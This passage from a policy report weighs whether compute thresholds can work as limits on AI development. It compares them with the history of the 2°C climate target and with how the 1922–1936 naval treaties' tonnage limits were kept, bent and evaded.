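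Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with these techniques, a model needs only a tenth as much pre-training to reach the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. If Epoch AI is right about the two models, a ceiling set between their compute totals would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

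Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, usually added about 1 percent to the total. That advice soon became outdated. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months. A count that included both would then capture most of the increase, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. But the gains that took little compute would have come earlier, before the count rose much.

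Developers can also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Rivals would have to agree whether the teacher's training counts towards the smaller model's total. If it does, a tiny model distilled from an existing large one would exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If it doesn't, developers could transfer much of the large model's ability without approaching the ceiling. Heim and Koessler note that the preamble to the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this doesn't settle whether the teacher's own training counts.

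A model can also gain ability after training if its users let it reason for longer, or have it answer a question many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses such methods. These figures are an illustration rather than a measurement, but the higher one equals the American reporting trigger and the lower one equals MIRI's ceiling. The legal thresholds that the paper reviews do not count the computing a model uses when it answers questions.

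These gains have limits. The developer pays for training once, but someone pays for the extra computing every time the model is used this way. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing, though it also shows a case in which a 10,000-fold increase kept helping. It warns that counting this computing toward the threshold would make the total depend on how people use a model as well as on how the developer trained it. An inspector could then approve a model that later exceeded the threshold because of how someone else used it.

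### How long a line lasts

*Effective compute* accounts for these improvements by multiplying the training compute a developer uses by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If better algorithms and data make training three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A training run of 10^24 operations matches an original run of 10^26 once efficiency has grown a hundredfold. If efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year, this takes 2/log₁₀(*r*) years. That time depends heavily on *r*, and researchers disagree widely about what *r* is.

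The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, is that pre-training algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues, put many benchmarks on one scale and found rates higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A factor of 6, twice the 2024 estimate, would fit that description. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10.

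MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rates. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach that score fell from 2023 to 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average with scores weighted by the author's judgement was about 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until a 10^24 run matches an original 10^26 run | Effective compute of a 10^24 run after three years |
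|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2024 paper led by Ho | 4.2 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | Twice the 2024 estimate | 2.6 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 10^27 |
| 16 times | MIRI's median | 1.7 | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 × 10^29 |

All of these rates are uncertain. Epoch AI found published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and gives an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 for its own guess. MIRI's author expects about 20 for the next year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. At the ends of that range, a hundredfold gain would take about ten months or more than six years. Few developers publish their training compute, so some trends are based on a handful of models. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is.

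A ceiling may stay tied to danger for longer than the table suggests, for two reasons. The first is that some improvements help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this holds generally, part of the measured progress came from developers making their runs bigger, and a ceiling would stop that part. But the experiment used runs far smaller than any proposed line, so it is weak evidence about what would happen at 10^24.

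The other reason is that MIRI measured how fast developers catch up with abilities that some model already has, which they may do partly by distilling that model. Under MIRI's draft treaty, today's large models would stay in use and could still be distilled, but nobody would have a stronger one to copy. A small training run might therefore match today's best models within a few years but take much longer to surpass them, and MIRI thinks the serious danger comes from models that surpass them.

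Reporting triggers also go out of date by catching too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Regulators could review scores of ordinary models while a more efficient and more capable one stayed below the line.

### Restricting research as well

MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into more powerful algorithms to slow the progress that makes the line go out of date. MIRI expects compute to track capability better under such a ban. Inspectors of monitored training runs would approve only algorithms that existed before the treaty.

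This would give rivals much more to check. Large clusters of chips need buildings and power, and the chips come from a few factories, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a small computer or on paper. Inspectors would have to track researchers, some of whom might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments would also have to convince each other that their classified laboratories were not doing such research, which is hard even for a government that has nothing to hide. Because a breach could stay hidden for years, a rival's threat to resume racing would deter it less.

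The treaty might also miss much of the progress. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains have probably come from better data rather than new algorithms, and MIRI says its draft limits improvements in data only "to some extent". A team that filtered its training text more carefully might not appear to be doing forbidden research. To prevent distillation, inspectors would also have to know where a model's training data came from.

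*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A likely reason is that six months of progress would multiply effective compute by 1.7 at the 3-times rate, by 3.2 at the 10-times rate and by 7.7 at the 60-times rate.

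He does not estimate how many years a compute regime would remain workable, because he sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He does say that the approach would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from some failures of chip monitoring. This is a reason to restrict research early, before researchers publish methods that would undermine the line.

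Small clusters would become a problem long before then. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year at full speed. If efficiency kept growing at the 3-times rate, a year's work on such a cluster would match an original run of 10^26 after about 4.8 years. At the 10-times rate it would take 2.3 years, and at the 60-times rate 1.3 years. Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored chips, but then they would have to inspect many more people.

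Barnett sees two advantages for inspectors. Few people can advance frontier AI research, so a government that gathered them for a secret project might attract attention. Making a model dangerous through computing at the time of use may also require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If AI systems could do the research themselves, inspectors would lose the first advantage, since a government could run a secret programme with hardly any scientists.

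A fixed compute limit becomes looser as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a developer who obeys a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can use 81 times as much effective compute after four years, so rivals would move closer to the true threshold without breaking the rule. A temperature limit does not have this problem, because two degrees of warming is the same amount in 2050 as in 2010, however much engines and power stations improve.

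## Did the 2°C climate target work as a stand-in for unknown danger?

In 1992 governments signed a UN climate convention that committed them to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Its drafters deliberately left out any number, according to David Victor, a political scientist who attended most of the negotiation (*Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming*, 2014). By 2009 the leaders of the largest economies had nevertheless agreed that the world should warm by no more than 2°C above its pre-industrial temperature, although no scientist had found a threshold at that temperature.

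### Where the number came from

*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the 2°C target to two papers that the economist William Nordhaus wrote in the 1970s. Nordhaus suggested keeping the climate within its natural range. He reasoned that global temperature had varied by about 5°C between different climates and was already near the top of that range, so another 2 or 3°C would take it beyond anything in the past several hundred thousand years. He offered no data for this and called his method of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory". He also measured warming from the temperature of his own day, whereas governments now measure it from before industrialisation. By 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion. In his later models, which weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, the best outcome was a rise of about 3.5°C.

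Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, likewise traces the target to rules of thumb that scientists and economists devised from the 1970s onwards. In 1990 a Stockholm Environment Institute report for an international advisory group on greenhouse gases gave 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. Nordhaus had given the same number, but his was based on the range of past climates and the report's on the expectation that damage would speed up.

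In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change, the WBGU, derived a 2°C limit from past temperatures. Over roughly the past 800,000 years the global average had ranged from about 10.4°C in the coldest ice age to 16.1°C in the warmest period between ice ages. The council allowed half a degree of tolerance at each end, which put the upper limit at 16.6°C. The world stood at 15.3°C and had already warmed by 0.7°C, so it could warm by another 1.3°C, for a total of 2°C. That total depended on the tolerance the council chose. With no tolerance it would have been 1.5°C, and with a full degree it would have been 2.5°C.

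The physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber supplied the reasoning behind this calculation and persuaded Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, to support the target. The Council of the European Union adopted it in 1996, citing the seriousness of the risk and the speed of the warming. In 2005 EU officials added that the benefits of a 2°C limit outweighed its costs. Jaeger and Jaeger checked the figures the officials cited and found that tightening the limit from 2.5 to 2°C would save about 0.5 percent of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07 percent. If those figures were right, the EU should have chosen a much lower limit, perhaps 1°C.

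In July 2009 the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, recognised what they called "the scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C. The Copenhagen Accord used similar words that December, although the conference only took note of the accord and did not adopt it. According to the MIT Climate Portal, governments first wrote 2°C and 1.5°C into an international accord at Cancun in 2010. In the 2015 Paris Agreement they promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

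In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues pointed out that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as a safe level. They described the target as a political consensus on what policymakers then thought achievable and tolerable. Jaeger and Jaeger had noticed earlier that politicians treated the target as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political matter, so each group relied on the other for the target's authority.

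### The limit as a focal point

Jaeger and Jaeger also asked whether anyone could justify the number after the fact. If 2°C were a threshold of danger, some part of the climate ought to break down there. They looked first at the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe. Simulations suggested that it would survive up to about 2.5°C, and one assessment found that its collapse would do only modest economic damage, which would support a looser limit. Evidence on sea level supported a stricter one. In the past, sea level had moved by about 20 metres for each degree, and 2°C of warming might eventually raise it by more than 30 metres over thousands of years. Weighing costs against benefits did not settle the matter either, because Nordhaus's figures supported 3.5°C, while others consistent with Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics could support 2°C.

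They argued that 2°C is a focal point, like a 50 km/h speed limit in a city. A limit of 47 or 53 would be about as safe, but 50 is the number everyone expects. Officials can pick it, apply it and revise it later if they learn it is wrong. They thought 2 was a much better focal point than 1.5, and that people grasp a temperature more easily than a gas concentration. They accepted that 3°C or 2° Fahrenheit might have worked as well.

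This explains well why diplomats settled on 2°C, but by Barrett's reasoning, an uncertain threshold still tempts each country to cut emissions too little, whatever number they settle on. Climate negotiators clearly faced an uncertain threshold, since the WBGU's tolerance alone could move the limit by half a degree either way.

Jaeger and Jaeger thought it naive to imagine that countries would risk disrupting their economies just because they expected others to do the same. They hoped that an economy can settle into several stable patterns, one of them with almost no emissions, and that pioneering countries would show the rest that they could move to it and prosper. *Tipping and reference points in climate change games* argues similarly that once enough has been invested in clean technology, market forces will complete the change. If so, countries would face a coordination game, but because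 clean energy had become cheap, and the target would have helped only by encouraging the early investment.

### Victor and Kennel's case for dropping it

Victor and Charles Kennel, a former NASA official, argued in *Nature* in 2014 that governments should give up the target. They considered it effectively unachievable and complained that politicians could use it to "pretend that they are organising for action", as quoted by edie, a news site on sustainable business. Victor told National Geographic that the number was poorly connected to the damage people were doing to the climate. Kennel's more basic objection, in *'Ditch the 2C warming goal'* (2014), was that a temperature goal "does not tell what countries should do to achieve it", so diplomats who negotiate one do not know what they are signing. Victor and Kennel proposed tracking a set of planetary "vital signs" instead.

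Several climate scientists replied within days. Stefan Rahmstorf wrote on RealClimate, a blog by climate researchers, that policy needs a numerical long-term goal, because without one nobody can judge whether countries are doing enough. Hare, Schleußner and Schaeffer, in *UN climate change talks*, compared dropping the goal to doctors dithering over a critically ill patient. *Ditch the 2°C limit?* warns that reopening an agreement that took so long to reach would invite inaction. This is close to Schelling's reason for defending an arbitrary point.

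Rahmstorf's point has held up well. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the gap between what countries promise and what the goal requires, which it could not calculate without a goal. Victor and Kennel were right that the number did not specify what any one country should do, but neither would their vital signs. One of these, the heat stored in the oceans, results from all countries' emissions combined, just as air temperature does.

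### A limit that no single country can break

Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) called the 2°C target climate change's "speed limit", but a speed limit applies to each driver, and the police can stop anyone who exceeds it. Jaeger and Jaeger conceded that the target does not describe individual actions in this way. It is more like a rule that a city's drivers must together cause fewer than a hundred accidents a year.

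A line can restrict each party's conduct or an outcome that all the parties produce together. No single act crosses a line on an outcome, so everyone can blame the rest. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. UNEP estimates that about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide add 0.1°C to peak warming, so the American increase added about 0.00007°C. No one could say that it had broken the 2°C limit, or any other temperature limit.

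Scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of carbon dioxide because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. Each limit therefore implies a *carbon budget*, the total that people can still emit before reaching it. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. By UNEP's ratio, and ignoring other gases, people can emit roughly 200 billion more tonnes before warming reaches 1.5°C, which would take five years at the current rate, and about 1,200 billion before it reaches 2°C, which would take thirty.

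Countries still have to divide the budget. Suppose 1,000 tonnes remain for two countries. A has 100 people and emits 60 tonnes a year, and B has 400 people and emits 40. If they divide the budget by population, A gets 200 tonnes, enough for just over three years at its current rate, and B gets 800, enough for twenty years. If they divide it by current emissions, each gets enough for ten years. Both rules are simple, and each sounds fair to the country that gains from it, so neither stands out to both countries as 2°C did.

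In 2009 the WBGU proposed dividing a global emissions budget among countries by population. Jaeger and Jaeger report that this would have required industrial countries to cut emissions by about 80 percent by 2030 and countries like China to make similar cuts by 2050. They thought it highly unlikely that any major country would try.

Governments had already tried to limit countries' conduct through the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which gave each industrial country a binding limit on its emissions but set none for developing countries, including China. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew. The limits made it clear which countries were failing, but a country could escape its limit by leaving.

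The Copenhagen conference failed to negotiate national shares of emissions cuts. The US Senate was unlikely to ratify binding cuts, and the large developing economies did not want to accept them. Under the Paris Agreement, each country therefore writes its own pledge and submits a new one every five years. It is legally required to make a pledge and take measures towards it, but not to achieve it. *2°C* (2011), a working paper from the French policy institute IDDRI, notes that at an earlier stage of the negotiations the temperature target was the most readable formulation on offer, but also "the vaguest and the least directly binding". Governments could agree on the target partly because it did not commit any of them to a particular cut.

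When the threshold was uncertain, players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game pledged generously and then contributed far less. Countries' climate pledges are themselves too small, though the cause may be similar. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that emissions must fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to follow the path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least. Meeting every current pledge in full would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

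Most proposed lines for AI avoid the problem of blame. If inspectors discovered a training run of 10^25 FLOP, they would know which developer had crossed a ceiling of 10^24. But such a cap gives every party the same limit from the start, whatever its needs or its lead, and climate negotiators repeatedly failed to set national limits that all the large emitters would accept.

### From 2°C to 1.5°C

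Low-lying island states pressed for a lower limit because the sea would threaten their existence at 2°C. A 2001 study gave them some support by suggesting that water shortages would worsen sharply beyond about 1.5°C, although it ignored people's ability to adapt. The research institute IIASA (2015) noted that many countries wanted 1.5°C, while the world was heading for 3 to 5°C. Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, defended the combination of limits that governments had agreed on.

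The Paris conference also asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to study the lower limit of 1.5°C. Its 2018 report projected that 70 to 90 percent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. To stay at 1.5°C, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero, when people remove as much as they emit, around 2050.

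The net-zero date proved more useful than the temperature target in one way, since a country can apply net zero to itself without negotiating a share of global emissions. Zero is also a more obvious limit than any other amount, and Schelling made the same point about poison gas. But governments have chosen different years (2050 for the EU, 2060 for China and 2070 for India), and a leader gives up very little by making a promise that falls due decades later.

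Jaeger and Jaeger had expected 1.5°C to make a poor focal point, yet within a decade it had largely displaced 2°C in politics and law. A determined group of countries, a treaty and an IPCC report seem to have mattered more than having a round number. The World Meteorological Organization put the average global temperature for 2024 at about 1.55°C above the late nineteenth century, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. This did not count as a breach, because the Paris limits apply to averages over decades, which smooth out natural swings from year to year. Scientists using a twenty-year average of measured temperatures alone would confirm a crossing about ten years after it happened.

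In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion, requested by the UN General Assembly after a campaign led by Vanuatu, that treated 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. The court held that each state's pledge must reflect the highest ambition it can manage, and that the state must work seriously to fulfil it. The judges also considered it scientifically possible to work out each state's contribution to global emissions, which weakens the excuse that everyone's emissions mix together. The opinion is not binding and sets no emissions limit for any country, but it moves the legal question from the shared temperature goal to what each state does.

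### Projected warming, policy and law

By October 2026 UNEP considered a breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). On the best path it could find, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is unsure that this can be done.

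UNEP revises its forecasts every year. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, and those for 2026 come from Mail & Guardian's account.

| Year of report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries fulfil their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their net-zero targets, UNEP expects warming of about 2.1°C. In 2025 it attributed 0.1°C of the apparent improvement to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The withdrawal took effect in 2026, and UNEP removed the American pledge from its count. This made the gap between pledges and policies appear smaller, because the United States had been far from meeting its pledge.

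The longer trend is better. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasts stood at 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. They have since fallen by between 0.2 and 0.9°C, depending on which figures one compares. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in the decline. Emissions grew by about 1.7 percent a year before 2016 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since. UNEP also finds that renewable energy has boomed, coal and oil have grown more slowly than forecasters expected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places, according to The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026).

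Nobody can say how much of this the target caused. Solar panels were getting cheaper before 2015, and governments also wanted cleaner air and secure energy supplies. The target probably contributed, since it gave officials and campaigners a standard for judging plans, but cheap technology may have slowed the growth in emissions more than any agreed limit did. The target's effect on total emissions has been modest at best. Emissions reached about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as the year before, and UNEP can't yet tell whether they have peaked.

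The 2°C target shaped Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which binds the government to national carbon budgets. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by 2020, relying on estimates of what industrial countries had to do to keep warming below 2°C. In both cases the target became enforceable only after a legislature or court turned it into a duty for one government that a national authority could insist on, and no such authority exists above states.

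At the 31st annual conference under the UN convention, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, countries disagreed mainly about fossil fuels and finance rather than the temperature limit. The final draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and accepted that the world would exceed it, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft, which lacked a clear commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for threatening to walk out and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on money. Because the whole text was rejected, the conference ended without a joint statement of the limit, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses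 without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The delegates also failed to agree on what a national pledge should contain and postponed that question to the next conference.

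## Did the naval treaties' ship limits hold between rivals?

Unlike the 2°C target, the naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 limited what each rival could build, as a compute ceiling would. The governments that signed feared each other's fleets and the cost of outbuilding them, and nobody thought that a 35,000-ton battleship was safe and a 36,000-ton one disastrous. The treaties are therefore good evidence on whether rivals keep to an agreed limit, but not on whether such a limit can protect them from an unknown danger.

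After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were heading for a race in *capital ships*, meaning battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battle cruisers. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) collects historians' studies of how they avoided it. In 1916 Congress had approved a programme that would give the United States a navy as strong as any other. Japan planned a front line of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and by 1921 the British government expected to have to build at least eight new capital ships. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, feared the kind of tension that naval rivalry with Germany had caused before 1914.

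In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to stop building capital ships and scrap some of them if the other powers did the same. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. Its full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). No new capital ship could have a displacement, or weight, of more than 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Each power also accepted a limit on its total tonnage.

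| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Ratio | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Cruisers, the smaller warships that scouted for the fleet and guarded trade routes, could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. The treaty set no limit on how many cruisers each power could build.

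### How the negotiators reached the figures

Hughes proposed that each navy stop where it stood, so the ratio roughly followed existing strength. Japan's naval leaders wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, but accepted six after the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. France wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's but gave way because it could not afford to build one.

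The totals allow exactly fifteen ships of the largest permitted size each for Britain and the United States, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The size limit was close to what the powers already had, much as the EU's 10^25 FLOP line was for AI models. Britain kept the 41,200-ton Hood as an exception. The next largest ships on the treaty's list were Japan's Mutsu and Nagato, at 33,800 tons each, and the Mutsu carried 16-inch guns.

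Hughes's rule that everyone should stop building at once set a clear limit, but the countries changed it over one ship. Japan hurried to finish the Mutsu and refused to scrap it. To compensate, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, the Nelson and the Rodney. Both countries had to scrap older ships in exchange, and there were no further concessions.

The delegates limited the size of cruisers but not their number, because they could not agree on anything stricter. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain would not limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to fight them. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog about warships, adds that Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted it to have. The delegates based the size limit on Britain's Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons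 and carried 7.5-inch guns, so no navy had to give up a cruiser it already had.

### Ships that rivals could count

Fanning (1994) reports in *Peace and Disarmament* that the delegates measured ships by tonnage because it was the simplest way. A ship's guns, speed and armour were usually related to its size. The powers had to tell each other when they laid down a new capital ship or carrier and give its displacement, length, width and depth in the water, but they sent no inspectors.

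The treaty powers hardly needed inspectors to count each other's battleships. A yard took years to build one while foreign naval attachés and newspapers watched, and the finished ship had to go to sea to be useful. Rivals would have noticed an extra battleship early enough to start their own before the builder gained anything, so there was little to gain from a breach, as in the repeated race. A power also had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty, which made a sudden legal exit difficult.

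These limits held. The powers scrapped or converted ships they had already begun, and none of the five secretly built an extra battleship while the treaty was in force. Hughes said the treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in competition of naval armaments". He was right about the number of battleships, but competition continued in ships the treaty limited less strictly.

### Cruisers grow to the limit

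Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. After 1922 the major navies wanted 10,000-ton cruisers, because no admiral wanted to send out a ship that a rival's cruiser could outgun. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended seventeen ships of that size and Japan began building four. The following year Congress authorised eight, each with 8-inch guns. Sailors called ships of this type "treaty cruisers".

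Building cruisers right up to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit is an example of *bunching*, the clustering of parties just inside a limit, which also appears in government budgets. The treaty was not the only cause. American officers had already asked for 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, because they had few bases in the Pacific and needed long-range ships. Without a limit, cruisers might have grown larger still, but the maximum became the normal size because each navy expected its rivals to reach it.

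Britain suffered most from this. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the cruiser limit was so high that Britain could not afford as many treaty cruisers as it needed, and it tried to lower the limit at the next two conferences. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, concludes that arms control tends to move competition into areas an agreement leaves uncontrolled. John Maurer, in his chapter of the book he edited with Goldstein, accepts that this happened with cruisers but points out that the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been.

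The powers also improved their battleships. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each old ship. The United States and Japan used this permission heavily, and British policymakers complained that the Americans were exceeding it.

### Geneva and London

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in June 1927 to limit cruisers, while France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns, which suited an empire with long trade routes and bases worldwide. The United States wanted fewer, larger ships with 8-inch guns. No single size was fair to both, and equal tonnage would not have settled which size to build. The Americans asked the British and Japanese to work out a compromise, then rejected the result. The conference ended in August without a treaty, and Congress responded with the largest naval construction bill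 in a decade.

Three years later, in London, the same governments succeeded by dividing cruisers into two kinds. A *heavy cruiser* carried guns wider than 6.1 inches, and a *light cruiser* carried guns of that size or smaller. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, an encyclopaedia entry, lists the totals they agreed on.

| Power | Heavy cruisers, tons | Light cruisers, tons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
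| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

Britain and the United States ended up nearly level in cruisers overall, and each had more of the type it preferred. President Hoover overrode his naval advisers to get this compromise, which shows that rivals who want different lines can sometimes draw two and trade between them. He also let Japan have about seven tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined for every ten American tons, the ratio it had failed to get for battleships. France and Italy could not settle their own dispute and stayed out of the cruiser limits.

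The treaty did the most political harm in Japan. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it over the objections of the naval general staff, and a gunman fatally wounded him later that year. Fanning says that his death contributed to the fall of Japan's last liberal cabinet before 1945.

### What counted as a ton

A limit in tons requires agreement on what to weigh. The negotiators in Washington invented *standard displacement*, the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or spare boiler water. If fuel had counted, a navy that needed to cross the Pacific would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. The Pensacola class, the first American treaty cruisers, displaced 9,100 tons by this measure and 11,512 fully loaded, so about 2,400 tons did not count.

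The American and Japanese navies both used the Washington Treaty's wording to get around its limits. The American navy listed its new carriers Lexington and Saratoga at 33,000 tons each, the most the treaty allowed, though they displaced about 36,000. It justified the difference by citing the clause that allowed 3,000 tons of added protection on old ships, since it was converting both from unfinished battle cruisers. The treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier Ryujo at about 8,000.

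The negotiators in London closed the gap for small carriers in 1930 by adding rules for those of 10,000 tons or less (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Battleships had needed only a few numbers because they could not be mistaken for other ships, but closing gaps like this one made the rules longer each time. By 1936 the rules included "minor war vessels", which displaced between 100 and 2,000 tons, had no torpedoes and no gun wider than 6.1 inches, and could not exceed twenty knots (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

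### Heavier than declared

Some governments simply lied. The table compares the standard displacement that they announced with approximate figures that became known later.

| Ships | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara class, Italian heavy cruisers | 10,000 | about 11,500 | 15% |
| Mogami class, Japanese light cruisers | 8,500 | about 11,200 | 32% |
| Littorio class, Italian battleships | 35,000 | about 40,700 | 16% |
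| Bismarck, German battleship | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% |

The Mogami figure includes steel that Japan added to correct weaknesses in the hulls, some of it after the treaties had expired. Understating the size of these ships gave Japan better cruisers and also left it more tonnage for other light cruisers, because the London Treaty limited total tonnage. Four ships at 8,500 tons used 34,000 tons of Japan's light cruiser allowance, while four at 11,200 would have used 44,800. The ships counted as light cruisers because of their 6.1-inch guns, which Japan replaced with 8-inch guns in 1939 and 1940.

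Rivals had suspicions about several of these ships. A British naval engineer reportedly said of the Mogami that the Japanese were either lying or building ships out of cardboard. In August 1936 the Zara-class cruiser Gorizia had to put into Gibraltar for repairs after an aviation fuel explosion. Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, says that dockyard workers and naval staff easily saw that the ship was far too heavy and had thicker armour than Italy admitted. They reported this to their superiors, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome. Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, confirms that the Gorizia was in the dockyard from 26 August to 8 September, but not what anyone found there.

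The same limits applied to the Bismarck because Germany had accepted them in a 1935 naval agreement with Britain. By early 1937 some British naval intelligence officers thought Germany was probably lying about the ship's size, according to Weapons and Warfare. The British government was trying to appease Hitler and did not welcome their view.

According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, six powers were designing or building battleships by the mid-1930s, but only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits. Baird Maritime's reviewer of Robert Stern's *The Battleship Holiday* says that all the powers bent the rules to varying degrees.

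Countries that broke the limits cheated on the weight of their ships, which outsiders could only estimate. They did not build whole battleships in secret. Compute is more like a ship's weight than the number of ships, since inspectors would have to estimate it too.

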